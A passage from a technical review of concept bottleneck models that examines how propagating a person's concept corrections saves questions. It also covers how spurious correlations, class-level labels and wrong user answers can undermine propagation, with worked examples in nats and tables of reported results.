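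Choosing better questions can also help as much as the updates do. On CIFAR-10, Park's policy of asking the question whose answer should be most informative about the label gave the hard CBM an AUC of 83.3%, slightly above the 83.0% of the stochastic CBM with the uncertainty policy. Combining the two improvements helped further, as the stochastic CBM reached 84.2% and the latent class model 85.4% with Park's policy. On CUB the policy made little difference, and the stochastic CBM did slightly worse with it.

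Real users may not follow any of these policies. Shin and colleagues also simulated correcting the concepts the model gets most wrong first, and this worked exceptionally well. A program can't use this order because it would have to know the true values in advance. But a birdwatcher who scans the list and fixes whatever is plainly wrong comes close to it. Such a user would probably need fewer corrections than the simulations suggest, with or without propagation.

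### Switching off the dependence

Comparisons between designs involve several differences at once. Park's test with a single latent class is cleaner because it changes only the dependence between concepts. On CIFAR-100, the AUC was 44.8% with one class and 48.9% with ten.

Park didn't retune the other settings for the one-class model, which could have put it at a disadvantage. Any disadvantage seems small, since the separately tuned hard CBM reached only 45.2%.

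About two thirds of the 4.1-point gain in AUC is present before any correction, when accuracy is 35.8% with one class and 38.6% with ten. The average rise above these starting points is 9.0 points with one class and 10.4 with ten. With 200 classes, the AUC gain is 6.3 points, and about two thirds of it is again present before any correction.

This subtraction slightly understates what propagation contributes. Intervention curves tend to converge as more true values are supplied, so a head start would normally shrink, and a model that keeps its lead must be benefiting from the corrections. On CIFAR-100, a third of the gain is therefore a low estimate of what the updates contribute, but it is far from the whole improvement that the AUC suggests.

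### Why better concepts don't always improve the label

Propagation often improves concept predictions more than label predictions. Realignment halved the concept loss on CUB but raised average label accuracy by less than two points. When Vandenhirtz and colleagues corrected CIFAR-10 concepts in random order, the first few corrections improved the stochastic CBM's concept predictions without a matching improvement in its label predictions. They suspect the concepts from CLIP are too noisy.

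More generally, an inferred value, unlike a person's answer, adds no new information, because the model computes it from the image and the answers it already has. Suppose a person confirms a yellow breast and the model infers a yellow belly. The inference corrects one more concept, but if the label predictor already favours yellow species because of the breast, the belly colour mostly repeats the same evidence. The update improves the label only if the predictor would otherwise have handled that evidence wrongly, for example because a wrong value for the belly was pulling it towards a grey species.

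Fixing the last few wrong concepts also improves label accuracy more than fixing the first few. Shin and colleagues found that a single wrong concept raises the label error on CUB by 25%. If an update cuts the number of wrong concepts for a bird from ten to five, concept accuracy improves a lot, but the remaining five may still lead the model to predict the wrong species.

The gap between concepts and labels does not appear in every experiment. When Hoffmann and colleagues chose corrections with the uncertainty policy, the per-image covariance matrix cut the average error over the curve by about a fifth for both concepts and labels. When they made corrections in random order, it cut the concept error by 37% and the label error by 29%.

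### Do the datasets flatter propagation?

The largest savings are on CUB, which is also the dataset most CBM research uses. Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers on CBMs since 2020 and found that 72 use CUB, 22 use AwA2 and 21 use CelebA.

CUB's concept labels describe species more than individual photographs. In the original data, a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert annotated each photograph, and the workers often disagreed about similar colours. Koh and colleagues replaced these annotations with the majority vote for each species, so if more than half of the crows are annotated as having black wings, every crow is given that label. They then kept the 112 concepts that were present in at least ten species.

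They acknowledge that the vote ignores differences between the sexes and between young and adult birds. Male red-winged blackbirds, for instance, are black with red shoulder patches and females are streaked brown, but every photograph of the species gets the same concept list. AwA2 has no attribute labels for individual photographs, only a table with one row for each kind of animal. Some attributes, such as "nocturnal", aren't visible in a photograph, so a model can predict them only by recognising the animal.

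On such data, a few answers that identify the class also settle every other concept. In Park's results on CUB, the latent class model has a negative log-likelihood of 1.21 for the full list of concepts, or 1.7 bits after dividing by ln 2. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so the model's remaining uncertainty about all 112 concepts after seeing the photograph amounts to about two well-chosen answers. On CIFAR-10, where the concept labels differ from image to image, the negative log-likelihood is 33.2, or 48 bits. No model could settle all 143 of those concepts by propagating a handful of answers.

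A birdwatcher in the field falls somewhere between these two cases. A bird's species constrains its colours and shape, but a real bird can be young, moulting or female, so an answer about one feature leaves more doubt about the others than it does in CUB. The estimate of ten corrections saved per misidentified bird is therefore probably too high for a birdwatcher.

The realignment results fit this explanation. Realignment improves concept loss substantially on AwA2 and CUB, and very little on CelebA, where each face has its own labels. But CelebA's concept set is also noisy and so small that a correction can update at most seven other concepts. That alone could explain the small gain.

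Datasets with labels for each example also show gains, so class-level labels can't fully explain the improvement. The latent class model's lead in AUC over the hard CBM is larger on the synthetic data and on CIFAR-100 than on CUB, although a lead of a few points means more on CUB, where the hard CBM already averages 96%.

However, these datasets may favour propagation for other reasons. In the synthetic data, Vandenhirtz and colleagues generate the logits of all 100 concepts from ten shared random factors plus a little independent noise. The shared factors account for about 95% of the variance, so the concepts are far more closely linked than most real ones. On CIFAR, CLIP derives every concept label from one summary of the image. If that summary is misleading, many labels may be wrong together, and a model can learn to predict these shared errors. That would count as successful propagation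 in the experiment, but it wouldn't help a person who reports what is actually in the picture.

Two experiments could settle much of this. One would train the same models on CUB's original annotations for each photograph, which keeps the birds and the concepts but removes the majority vote. Those annotations are noisy, so the results would need to be compared with a hard CBM trained on the same data. The other would use the knee x-rays from Koh and colleagues' original study, which none of the comparisons above uses. Radiologists graded the concepts for each x-ray, and two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different findings.

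### What the updates cost to compute

The chain is the slowest design at making predictions. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the autoregressive CBM took about 15 times as long as a hard CBM to process the CUB test set, because it samples the concepts one after another. A training pass took no longer than for the other models, because it doesn't need this sampling.

The stochastic CBM was as fast as the hard CBM in that test, but the test didn't include corrections. Park timed how long the program took to correct ten concepts on each of 512 images and predict the labels again. The parameter counts cover only the part of each model that predicts the concepts and the label from 256 image features.

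| | 100 concepts | 300 concepts | 900 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM: parameters | 25,700 | 77,100 | 231,000 |
| Latent class CBM: parameters | 29,300 | 82,700 | 243,000 |
| Stochastic CBM: parameters | 1.3 million | 11.7 million | 104 million |
| Hard CBM: correction step | 0.8 ms | 1.0 ms | 1.7 ms |
| Latent class CBM: correction step | 1.1 ms | 1.4 ms | 2.8 ms |
| Stochastic CBM: correction step | 673 ms | 725 ms | 1,189 ms |

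The stochastic CBM is slow here because the confidence-region rule solves an optimisation problem for every image. A fixed rule for setting the logits, such as the hard strategy, would avoid most of this computation. Even with the optimisation, the model takes about 2 milliseconds per image, which a person wouldn't notice.

The size of a per-image matrix is a more serious limit. The matrix needs a separate set of weights for every pair of concepts, so tripling the number of concepts multiplies the parameters by about nine. At 300 concepts, this part of the model is as large as ResNet-18, the image network that Park used for CUB. Vandenhirtz and colleagues name the quadratic growth in memory as a limitation, and reduced the number of samples on CIFAR-100 to save memory. A global matrix also grows quadratically, but it stores only one number per pair.

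The latent class model's figures are for a version with ten latent classes. A version with 200 latent classes draws 20 times as many concept lists to predict the label, but the two versions' main results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 match.

These delays are unlikely to matter for a single user. Shin and colleagues point out that an expert's time normally costs far more than running the network, so saving one question is worth a lot of computation.

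## What happens when the learned correlations are spurious?

Researchers call a correlation spurious if it holds in the training data but fails where people use the model. Propagation saves corrections only while the correlations between concepts stay roughly as they were in the training data. Suppose a model has learned that yellow breasts come with yellow bellies, and someone uses it on birds that don't fit this pattern. A correct answer about the breast will then change the belly's probability without justification.

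A short calculation shows how much damage spurious correlations could do. There is little experimental evidence, because nearly all studies of spurious correlations between concepts used models that don't propagate corrections.

### When a correct answer helps on average

For one photograph x, let q be the true distribution of the concepts and p the model's. A common score for a prediction is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. This is 0 for a prediction that is certain and right, and negative otherwise. The benefit of a correct answer about concept k (the breast) for the prediction of concept j (the belly) is the average change in this score:

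gain = E[log p(cⱼ | x, cₖ) − log p(cⱼ | x)]

The average is over the true distribution q. Adding and subtracting log q(cⱼ | x, cₖ) and log q(cⱼ | x) splits the gain into three parts:

gain = I_q(cⱼ; cₖ | x) + KL(q(cⱼ | x) ‖ p(cⱼ | x)) − E[KL(q(cⱼ | x, cₖ) ‖ p(cⱼ | x, cₖ))]

The first term, the mutual information, is how much the breast really reveals about the belly in this photograph. The second is how wrong the model's belly prediction was before the answer, and the third is how wrong it is afterwards, averaged over the possible answers. None of the three can be negative, so only the third can cause a loss.

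In the first bird example, the model starts with a probability of 0.5 for a yellow belly. It raises this to 0.8 if the person says the breast is yellow and lowers it to 0.2 if not. Suppose half of the birds in such photographs really do have yellow bellies, so the starting value is right. The gain, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), then depends on how often breast and belly match:

| Breast and belly really match in | True information | Error before | Error after | Gain |
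|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of cases, as learned | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | +0.19 |
| 50% of cases (independent) | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| 20% of cases (reversed) | 0.19 | 0 | 0.83 | −0.64 |

A standard CBM scores 0 in every row because its belly prediction never changes, so it has neither the gain in the first row nor the losses in the other two.

For a single bird, the update gains 0.47 nats if breast and belly match and loses 0.92 if they don't. Propagation therefore breaks even when they match in 66% of cases. The learned link doesn't have to be exactly right, but a stronger link leaves less room for error:

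| Match rate the model has learned | Gain if it is right | Loss if the concepts are independent | Break-even match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 55% |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.22 | 66% |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.83 | 78% |
| 99% | 0.64 | 1.61 | 85% |

The gain can't exceed 0.69 nats, the value of learning the answer to a 50/50 question for certain, but the loss has no upper limit.

Accuracy, which most papers report, can hide such a loss. If breast and belly are independent, the model gets half of the bellies right both before and after the update, so its accuracy stays the same while its probabilities get worse. Later, the uncertainty policy is unlikely to select a belly at 0.8 for correction, so the mistake stays.

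The second term explains how propagation can help even when correcting the breast adds no new information about the belly. Suppose an ornithologist could easily see that the breast and belly are both yellow, but the network is unsure about both. The mutual information is 0 because the photograph already settles the belly's color. The correct answer about the breast still raises the network's probability of a yellow belly from 0.5 to 0.8, and the whole gain of 0.47 nats comes from reducing the network's own error. Whether propagation helps therefore depends on how often the two concepts match in photographs that are hard for the network, in the place where people use it.

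### Four ways a correlation can mislead

The simplest spurious correlations arise by chance in the training sample. CUB's 112 concepts form 6,216 pairs. The training set has 4,796 photographs but at most 200 different concept lists, because all birds of a species share their annotations. Among 200 lists, about one unrelated pair in 20 would show a correlation beyond ±0.14, so even if all the pairs were unrelated, about 300 would appear linked. These links do no harm on the same 200 species, where they hold, but there is no reason to expect them in other birds.

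One of Park's experiments suggests that learning from too small a sample can make corrections less effective. Park kept the concept labels for only a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. Fifty corrections in random order then raised the latent class model's label accuracy only from 88.2% to 88.4%, while the hard CBM's rose from 85.3% to 87.6%. With complete labels, the two models had gained about the same. The hard CBM had just as few labels to learn from, so poorly estimated links are a likely cause, although results varied by almost a percentage point between training runs.

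A learned correlation can also mislead a model when the population changes. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage, which describes how far the cancer has spread. The two are correlated, but doctors define and assess them independently. Suppose a hospital starts a screening programme and finds more of the aggressive tumours before they spread. A model trained on earlier patients would then raise its estimate of the stage too far whenever a pathologist corrected the grade upwards. More training data from the earlier patients wouldn't help, because the correlation was real for them.

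A third problem arises when people label whole classes instead of individual images. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) defined 43 concepts, such as colours, shapes and numbers, for 43 kinds of German traffic sign and gave every image the concepts of its class. Of the 903 pairs of concepts, only 18 had test images for all four combinations of present and absent. An octagonal shape and the word "stop", for example, belong to the same single sign, so a model can learn only that they always go together. This kind of link causes the largest errors when it fails. If snow covers the lettering and a person confirms the octagon, the model will become almost certain that the word is visible. CUB's majority vote for each species has the same effect.

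Finally, the network may detect one concept from the visual evidence for another. This problem exists before anyone makes a correction, and it has the most experimental evidence.

### When the belly prediction is really about the breast

Heidemann and colleagues generated 10,000 images of simple 3D objects, each containing two to four of six shapes. In training, they made one pair of shapes occur together more often than chance. They then tested the concept predictions on images in which all the shapes occurred independently.

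When a ring (torus) was correlated with a faceted ball (icosphere), the network continued to recognise the ring at every level of correlation, but its accuracy for the ball began to fall when the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower level with less training data. When the two always occurred together, accuracy was 99.5% for the ring and 43.1% for the ball, so the network had learned only the easier shape. With cubes and spheres, the network instead half-learned both, with accuracies of 66.1% and 78.4%. Linking cubes to rings also lowered the accuracy for cylinders to 77.2%, probably because the network relies on shared visual features to recognise cubes and cylinders.

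The failure didn't show up on an ordinary test set, which had the same correlations as the training data. Nearly all the results on saved corrections come from such test sets, so they may not reveal similar failures in propagation.

The real datasets show milder signs of the same problem. On CUB, Heidemann and colleagues compared accuracy on photographs in which two concepts agree with accuracy on photographs in which only one is present. The gap was widest for strongly correlated pairs. Yellow breast and yellow belly are among the five most correlated pairs in the dataset.

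Hiding part of the image is a more direct test. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out either the part of the bird that a concept describes or an unrelated part. On CUB, hiding the described part changed the concept's predicted probability by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. A standard CBM still predicted a bird's tail colour when the tail was covered. In an example from Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, covering parts of a hummingbird raised the scores of several concepts that describe those parts, and the model still named the right species.

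CUB's labels encourage this behaviour. If every bird of a species has the same recorded tail colour, a network that recognises the head can work out the tail's label without seeing the tail. Raman and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such shortcuts. Suppose each of s values of other concepts predicts concept j with an error of at most α, and each value occurs with probability at least β. A predictor that uses only those other concepts then has an error of at most

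α + (1 − β)^s

With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and s = 10, that is about 0.08, so a belly detector could be right 92% of the time without using information from the belly. The second term assumes that the ten values occur independently. Correlated concepts usually aren't independent, so the real error could be higher.

A concept's prediction can depend on irrelevant pixels even when the concepts are uncorrelated. In synthetic images whose shapes were independent, Raman and colleagues changed a concept's predicted probability by at least 0.4 on average by altering pixels unrelated to it. They chose the alterations to have the largest effect, so ordinary images would be less affected.

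These studies didn't test propagation, but they affect how to compare it fairly with a standard CBM. If the belly detector relies mostly on the breast, a standard CBM's initial predictions already contain a spurious correlation. For a bird with a yellow breast and a grey belly, it predicts that both are yellow, and the belly prediction stays wrong after a person confirms the breast color. Its score of 0 in the table above means only that the correction adds no further harm.

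Propagation can undo some of this damage. Suppose evening light makes a grey breast look yellow, and the network has predicted a yellow belly from the same pixels. When a person says the breast isn't yellow, those pixels are no longer evidence for a yellow belly, so the predicted probability of one should fall. But if the belly really is yellow, the same update turns a correct prediction into a wrong one.

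### Concepts that leak into one another

In a soft bottleneck, the predicted probability for one concept can also encode information about another. For example, a probability of 0.62 for a breast concept might tend to occur with a yellow belly, and 0.58 with a grey one. Parisini and colleagues call this inter-concept leakage, which they define as learned concepts having more mutual information with each other than the true concepts have.

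They consider leakage between concepts a smaller threat to interpretability than leakage about the label. They think it may even be useful, because if the belly prediction is poor, the label predictor can recover some of the lost information from the breast's value. Hard bottlenecks prevent this leakage.

Inter-concept leakage and propagation both use correlations between concepts, but a correction affects them in opposite ways. With leakage, replacing 0.62 with 1 erases the information about the belly hidden in that value, so the label predictor can end up with less information. In a propagating model, the correlation is part of the model's probabilities, so the model uses it to update the other concepts after a correction. A model can do both, for instance if it propagates corrections through a soft bottleneck.

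Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which requires each component of the bottleneck to predict its own concept but doesn't stop the component from encoding other information. They add a penalty on whatever a component reveals about the image beyond its concept, so that changing the component changes only that concept. This would make propagation easier to check, because any remaining effect on other concepts would have to come from the model's explicit links.

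### Corrections when the images change

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied how well corrections work on images unlike the training data. In their main experiment, they added random black and white specks to test images and then supplied the true concept values in random order.

For a standard CBM, the accuracy curves for clean and noisy images ended at the same point, because each correction replaces a noisy prediction with a fixed value. The CEM remained much less accurate on noisy images even after a program had corrected every concept. Its "present" and "absent" vectors come from the image, so the noise still reaches the label predictor. The paper calls this leakage poisoning.

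None of the models in the main comparison updates other concepts after a correction, but the result suggests a distinction between hard bottlenecks and models with residual variables. In a hard bottleneck, a spurious link between concepts affects only the values the model infers, so it can lower accuracy in the middle of the intervention curve but not at the end, when a person has supplied every value. The residual variables in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* have no names, so nobody can overwrite them, and a spurious link between a concept and a residual variable still has an effect after the last correction.

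Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found that concept predictions are much less certain on noisy images. Less certain predictions change more when a correction spreads. For example, a correction that quadruples the odds of a yellow belly raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.8, but only from 0.02 to about 0.08. Noise therefore makes propagation stronger and the model more dependent on the correlations in its training data. This is appropriate if only the image is bad, but not if the birds also differ from those in the training data, and the model's uncertainty doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

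Their own model, MixCEM, uses uncertainty in a similar way. Each concept has a vector shared by all images, plus an image-specific addition that shrinks as the concept's prediction becomes less certain. On noisy images with an incomplete concept set, this improved accuracy after corrections by up to about 48% over a CEM. It protects the label from a noisy image but has no effect on links between concepts.

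They also trained models on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the background indicates the species during training but not in one of the test sets. On that test set, with all concepts set to their true values, MixCEM was more than ten points more accurate than a CEM trained on corrections. Xu and colleagues also tested their energy-based model, which does propagate corrections, on birds with changed backgrounds. But changing the background doesn't change which concepts each species has. A yellow breast still predicts a yellow belly as well as before, so the test can't show what happens when that correlation fails.

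A test in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) has a similar limitation because it measured label accuracy, not the response to corrections. In the test, each group of 20 bird species had its own level of noise, which made the noise a clue to the species. A model listed as CBM-AR, presumably the autoregressive CBM, reached 71.1% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for a jointly trained CBM and 71.2% for a CEM.

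### The missing experiment

There seems to be no experiment that trains a propagating model, changes how its concepts are correlated, and then measures how a correct answer about one concept affects the others. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) covers only the case where the correlations hold, and reports that corrections raise accuracy more when the correlations between concepts are stronger, as one would expect.

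De Felice and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment when they tested their causal model on coloured digits. Colour and digit were both concepts, and they were correlated differently in the training and test images. But the main result was label accuracy after a program supplied the true digit, which doesn't show whether supplying the digit made the colour predictions worse.

The robot drawings that Skirzyński and colleagues generate would suit the test well, because a researcher can set how often each combination of body parts occurs. Some parts, such as the knees, become invisible at low resolution. One could train a model on robots whose knees match their head shape 80% of the time, then supply the true head shape for low-resolution robots that match 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. If half of the robots have knees and the model has learned the link accurately, the knee prediction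 should gain 0.19 nats at 80%, lose 0.22 at 50% and lose 0.64 at 20%. Sharper images should bring all three figures closer to 0, since the network could then predict the knees from the image. A standard CBM would serve as the control.

Such a test would also distinguish between the designs. A latent class model and a covariance matrix can learn the same 80% match but update differently, because the matrix needs a rule for converting a human's "yes" into a logit. That rule often overshoots even when the correlation is real, so the matrix should lose more accuracy when the correlation fails.

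### Finding a bad link and cutting it

An expert who reviews the global covariance matrix of a stochastic CBM should catch absurd links, but may miss a plausible link that doesn't hold for the birds in question, such as the one between breast and belly. With hundreds of concepts, the expert can check only the strongest links.

Removing a link is harder than finding it. Suppose the logits for breast, crown and belly all have correlations of 0.8 with each other, and an expert wants to disconnect breast from belly. Setting only that correlation to 0 produces an invalid matrix, because two logits that both correlate this strongly with the crown's can't be uncorrelated with each other. Setting the direct link in the precision matrix to 0 gives a valid matrix, but it weakens the crown's correlations with breast and belly from 0.8 to about 0.50 and still leaves a correlation of about 0.25 between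 breast and belly. If the expert wants to keep the crown's correlations at 0.8, removing the direct link leaves a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between breast and belly. Correcting the breast would then still move the belly's logit 80% as much as before.

A cruder edit that works better is to leave the matrix unchanged and have the program skip updating the belly whenever the breast is the only corrected concept. This removes the unwanted update, but the resulting probabilities no longer come from one consistent distribution. A causal graph can exclude spurious links from the start if the graph is correct.

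Cutting a link can also show how much the model relied on it. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes an experiment in which most training photographs of beds contained cats, while the test photographs contained dogs. Setting the "cat" concept to zero without retraining lowered a linear CBM's accuracy on beds to 0%. Although that link ran from a concept to the label rather than to another concept, the result is a good reason to measure accuracy again after any edit.

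### Learning weaker links

The precision penalty in a stochastic CBM works best against weak links, which individually do little harm. A learned match rate of 60% loses only 0.02 nats if the concepts are independent, although 100 such links to a single corrected concept would lose about 2 nats in total. The penalty is much less effective against strong links, where a single failure does the most harm.

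Heidemann and colleagues tried to counter strong correlations by giving more weight in training to images that contain only one of the two correlated shapes. They trained a separate network for each concept. At a correlation of 0.88, a weight of 12 raised accuracy for the faceted ball on uncorrelated images from 93.4% to 97.0%. At 0.94, a weight of 14 raised it from 71.9% to 80.6%. Raman and colleagues likewise found that concept predictions depended less on irrelevant differences between images when the training data contained more combinations of concepts.

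The same weighting would also weaken the dependencies between concepts in a model that learns them. If two balanced concepts have a correlation of 0.88, they match in 94% of images. Counting each mismatch 12 times lowers the apparent match rate to 0.94/(0.94 + 12 × 0.06), or about 57%. The model would recognise each concept better but would hardly propagate corrections between them, which is worthwhile only if the correlation is likely to fail.

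A developer who isn't sure whether a correlation is spurious can weaken the update instead of changing the training data. Suppose it is equally likely that breast and belly match 80% of the time, as learned, and that they are independent. Moving the belly's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 then loses 0.015 nats on average, while moving it halfway, to 0.65, gains 0.046. The halfway update gains 0.14 nats instead of 0.19 if the link holds, and loses 0.05 instead of 0.22 if it doesn't. It requires no retraining because the program just averages the old and new probabilities.

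### Showing the changes and asking first

A program can also show the person what else a correction has changed, for example that the belly concept went from 0.5 to 0.8. This works for any design, including a realignment network, whose links nobody can inspect in advance. It also lets a birdwatcher judge the link by looking at the bird in front of them.

If one answer changes 40 concepts, a person needs longer to check them all than to make the corrections that propagation was supposed to save. A shorter list of only the concepts whose probability crossed 0.5 would catch the most important changes, but it would miss a wrong belly colour that rose from 0.55 to 0.95 for a grey-bellied bird.

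Checking a large update with the person can take far fewer questions than there are changes, because many of the changes often have the same cause. In the earlier example of a latent class model with sharp profiles, reporting that the breast isn't yellow lowered the probability of a yellow belly from 0.99 to 0.09, and it would lower the probability of every other yellow concept too. If the program prompts the person about the belly before accepting these changes, and the person says that it is yellow, the two answers cancel out and the probabilities of the other yellow concepts recover after that single question.

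The uncertainty policy is unlikely to select that question, because at 0.09 the belly looks nearly settled. The program would need a separate rule, such as asking about one of the changed concepts whenever a correction moves several of them across 0.5. Small updates don't justify an extra question, since asking about every change would cancel the reduction in questions.

The answers can also show whether a link holds in a new place. Whenever a person supplies a concept whose prediction an earlier correction had changed, the program can record whether the change helped. For the belly, this is a gain of 0.47 nats or a loss of 0.92 nats. If breast and belly were unrelated, about 40 such answers would typically put the average two standard errors below zero, and the program could stop using the link. The program would have to choose some of these questions at random, because a policy that asks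 only about uncertain concepts rarely checks those whose predictions propagation has made confident.

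## What happens when the person's correction is wrong?

In a standard CBM, a wrong correction leaves the other concepts unchanged. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025; not the Park behind the latent class model) deliberately supplied wrong values to standard CBMs in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. A few mistakes reduced accuracy only slightly in models trained on clean annotations, but much more in models trained on noisy ones.

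If a person mistakes a bird's grey breast for a yellow one and enters that as a correction, a model that propagates corrections can also predict a yellow belly, crown and throat, even if every correlation it learned is right.

### How many mistakes can propagation absorb?

In the first bird example, breast and belly each have a probability of 0.5 of being yellow, and they match 80% of the time. Now let the person give the wrong answer about the breast at a rate e. After a "yes", the breast really is yellow with probability 1 − e, so the belly is yellow with probability

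0.8 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × e = 0.8 − 0.6e

A model that trusts the person says 0.8 whatever e is. A model that allows for a 20% error rate says 0.68. The table gives the average gain in the log score of the belly prediction, in nats, compared with leaving it at 0.5:

| Person's real error rate | Belly yellow after a "yes" | Gain if the model says 0.8 | Gain if the model says 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | +0.19 | +0.16 |
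| 10% | 0.74 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| 20% | 0.68 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| 30% | 0.62 | −0.06 | +0.02 |

Propagation that trusts the person's answers stops helping when about 23% of them are wrong. A right answer improves the belly prediction by 0.19 nats on average and a wrong one worsens it by 0.64, so it takes more than three right answers to make up for one wrong one. The break-even error rate falls as the link between the concepts gets stronger, from 25% when they match 60% of the time to 19% at 95% and 14% at 99%.

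The table also shows that assuming too many errors is safer than assuming too few. Allowing for a 20% error rate is 0.04 nats worse if the person never errs, but 0.08 nats better if the person errs 30% of the time.

These figures are for a model that is undecided about the breast. When an answer contradicts a confident model, the person is more likely to be wrong. If a well-calibrated model gives a yellow breast a probability of 0.05, and someone who errs 10% of the time says it is yellow, the probability that it is yellow is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32. About two out of three such contradictions are therefore mistakes, and contradictions cause the largest updates. A correction is more likely to be right when a birdwatcher volunteers it, since people presumably speak up when they are sure.

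### Flipping the answers at random

Park tested this by flipping each simulated answer with a probability of 10% or 20%, using the same flips for every model, and used the uncertainty policy to choose the questions. "Trusting" models set the concept to whatever the person said, and "allowing" models accounted for the error rate. The stochastic CBM is the version with a per-image matrix.

| AUC (%) | CUB, 10% wrong | CUB, 20% wrong | CIFAR-10, 10% wrong | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong |
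|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM, trusting | 92.9 | 83.0 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| Stochastic CBM, trusting | 94.2 | 82.7 | 75.9 | 67.1 |
| Latent class CBM, trusting | 95.9 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 67.3 |
| Hard CBM, allowing | 83.4 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 74.6 |
| Stochastic CBM, allowing | 91.1 | 84.0 | 80.3 | 76.9 |
| Latent class CBM, allowing | 97.4 | 93.7 | 81.5 | 78.5 |

If the two propagating models treat every answer as correct, they still lead on CUB when 10% of the answers are wrong, but not when 20% are. At 20%, the hard CBM scores 13 points lower than with error-free answers, the stochastic CBM 15 and the latent class model 17, as one would expect if propagation spreads mistakes.

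However, the AUC is a rough measure of this, because by the end of the curve a model that accepts every answer has replaced all its predictions. If 20% of the answers are wrong, about 22 of the 112 CUB concepts end up wrong, compared with about five before any corrections. Propagation has nothing left to update at that point, so any remaining differences come from the label predictors. Accuracy on the uncorrected concepts after the first few answers would be a much better measure of how far mistakes spread.

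On CIFAR-10, trusting someone who is wrong 20% of the time is worse than not asking. The three models that treat the corrections as true average 66% to 68% accuracy over the curve, down from 69% to 71% before any correction. The models already predict about 86% of these concepts correctly, so a person who is 80% accurate makes the concept list less accurate overall.

The first few questions can still help, because the uncertainty policy starts with concepts where the model's predictions are close to guesses. Skirzyński and colleagues saw an early gain shrink in their robot task, although they chose the concepts most likely to change the label. With a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, a standard CBM's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.6% after up to one correction per robot, then fell to 86.0% when the expert answered every question about the selected robots.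 A program that treats its user's answers as correct should therefore stop asking once the model is more reliable than the user on the remaining concepts.

### Discounting an answer that doesn't fit

The latent class model needs only a small change to allow for mistakes. Its update multiplies each class weight by the probability of the person's answers under that class. For a "yes" about concept j, the trusting version uses pₖⱼ, the probability that the concept is present in class k. Park replaces it with the probability that the person *says* it is present:

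(1 − e) × pₖⱼ + e × (1 − pₖⱼ)

The first part of the sum covers the case where the concept is present and the person is right, and the second covers the case where the concept is absent and the person is wrong. For a "no", the model uses 1 minus the sum.

The new value always lies between e and 1 − e, so at a 10% error rate, one answer can change the odds between two classes by a factor of at most 9. In the earlier example with sharp profiles of 0.999 and 0.001, a trusted answer changes the odds by a factor of 999.

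In that example, a "no" about the breast lowered the probability of a yellow belly from 0.99 to 0.09. With the allowance for errors, the probability falls only to 0.92. If the bird is grey, this caution means the person has to answer more questions. A second "no", about the crown, lowers the probability of a yellow belly to 0.55, and a third lowers it to 0.12.

Allowing for errors also changes which answers outweigh the others when they conflict. For example, with two equally likely classes, a person might give three correct answers about concepts with profiles of 0.9 and 0.1, and one wrong answer about a concept with profiles of 0.999 and 0.001. The model that assumes every answer is correct gives the right class a probability of 0.42, because the wrong answer outweighs the other three. The model that allows for a 10% error rate gives it 0.91.

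This explains the rise from 82.3% to 93.7% on CUB with 20% errors. CUB also suits the method unusually well, because a wrong answer usually produces a list of concepts that matches no species. On CIFAR-10, where concepts vary within a class, the latent class model beats the stochastic CBM by less than two points.

### Why the allowance sometimes hurt the other models

For the hard and stochastic CBMs, Park used a simpler allowance, in which the program supplies 1 − e instead of 1 for a "yes" and e instead of 0 for a "no". On CUB, this lowered the hard CBM's AUC at both error rates and the stochastic CBM's AUC at the 10% rate. On CIFAR-10, it helped both models.

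The problem is probably that this allowance discards the model's own prediction. If the model gives a yellow breast a probability of 0.99 and the person agrees, the value drops to 0.9, whereas Bayes' rule would raise it to 0.999. If a hard CBM then samples 0s and 1s from the new value, the sampling adds its own mistakes to the person's. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, each corrected concept ends up wrong in 18% of the samples. Telling 200 species apart probably requires more accurate lists than telling ten classes apart.

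A hard CBM could do better by multiplying its own odds for the corrected concept by (1 − e)/e after a "yes" and dividing them by the same factor after a "no". Park's comparison doesn't include this version, so it is unclear how much of the latent class model's lead on CUB comes from checking answers against each other and how much comes from keeping the evidence from the photograph.

A Gaussian model can also weigh an answer by its reliability. *REC-CBM* (2026), a model for grading students' written answers, treats each concept score as a noisy measurement of a true value. It shrinks noisier scores more strongly and lets related concepts share evidence. Those scores come from the model, not a person, but the same arithmetic would work for corrections in a stochastic CBM if an error variance were added to the corrected concept's variance before computing the shift. With the earlier variance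 of 2 and covariance of 1.6, an error variance of 2 lowers the ratio used to pass a correction from breast to belly from 0.8 to 0.4. This would be only an approximation, because a wrong "yes" is not a small Gaussian error.

### Letting the person express doubt

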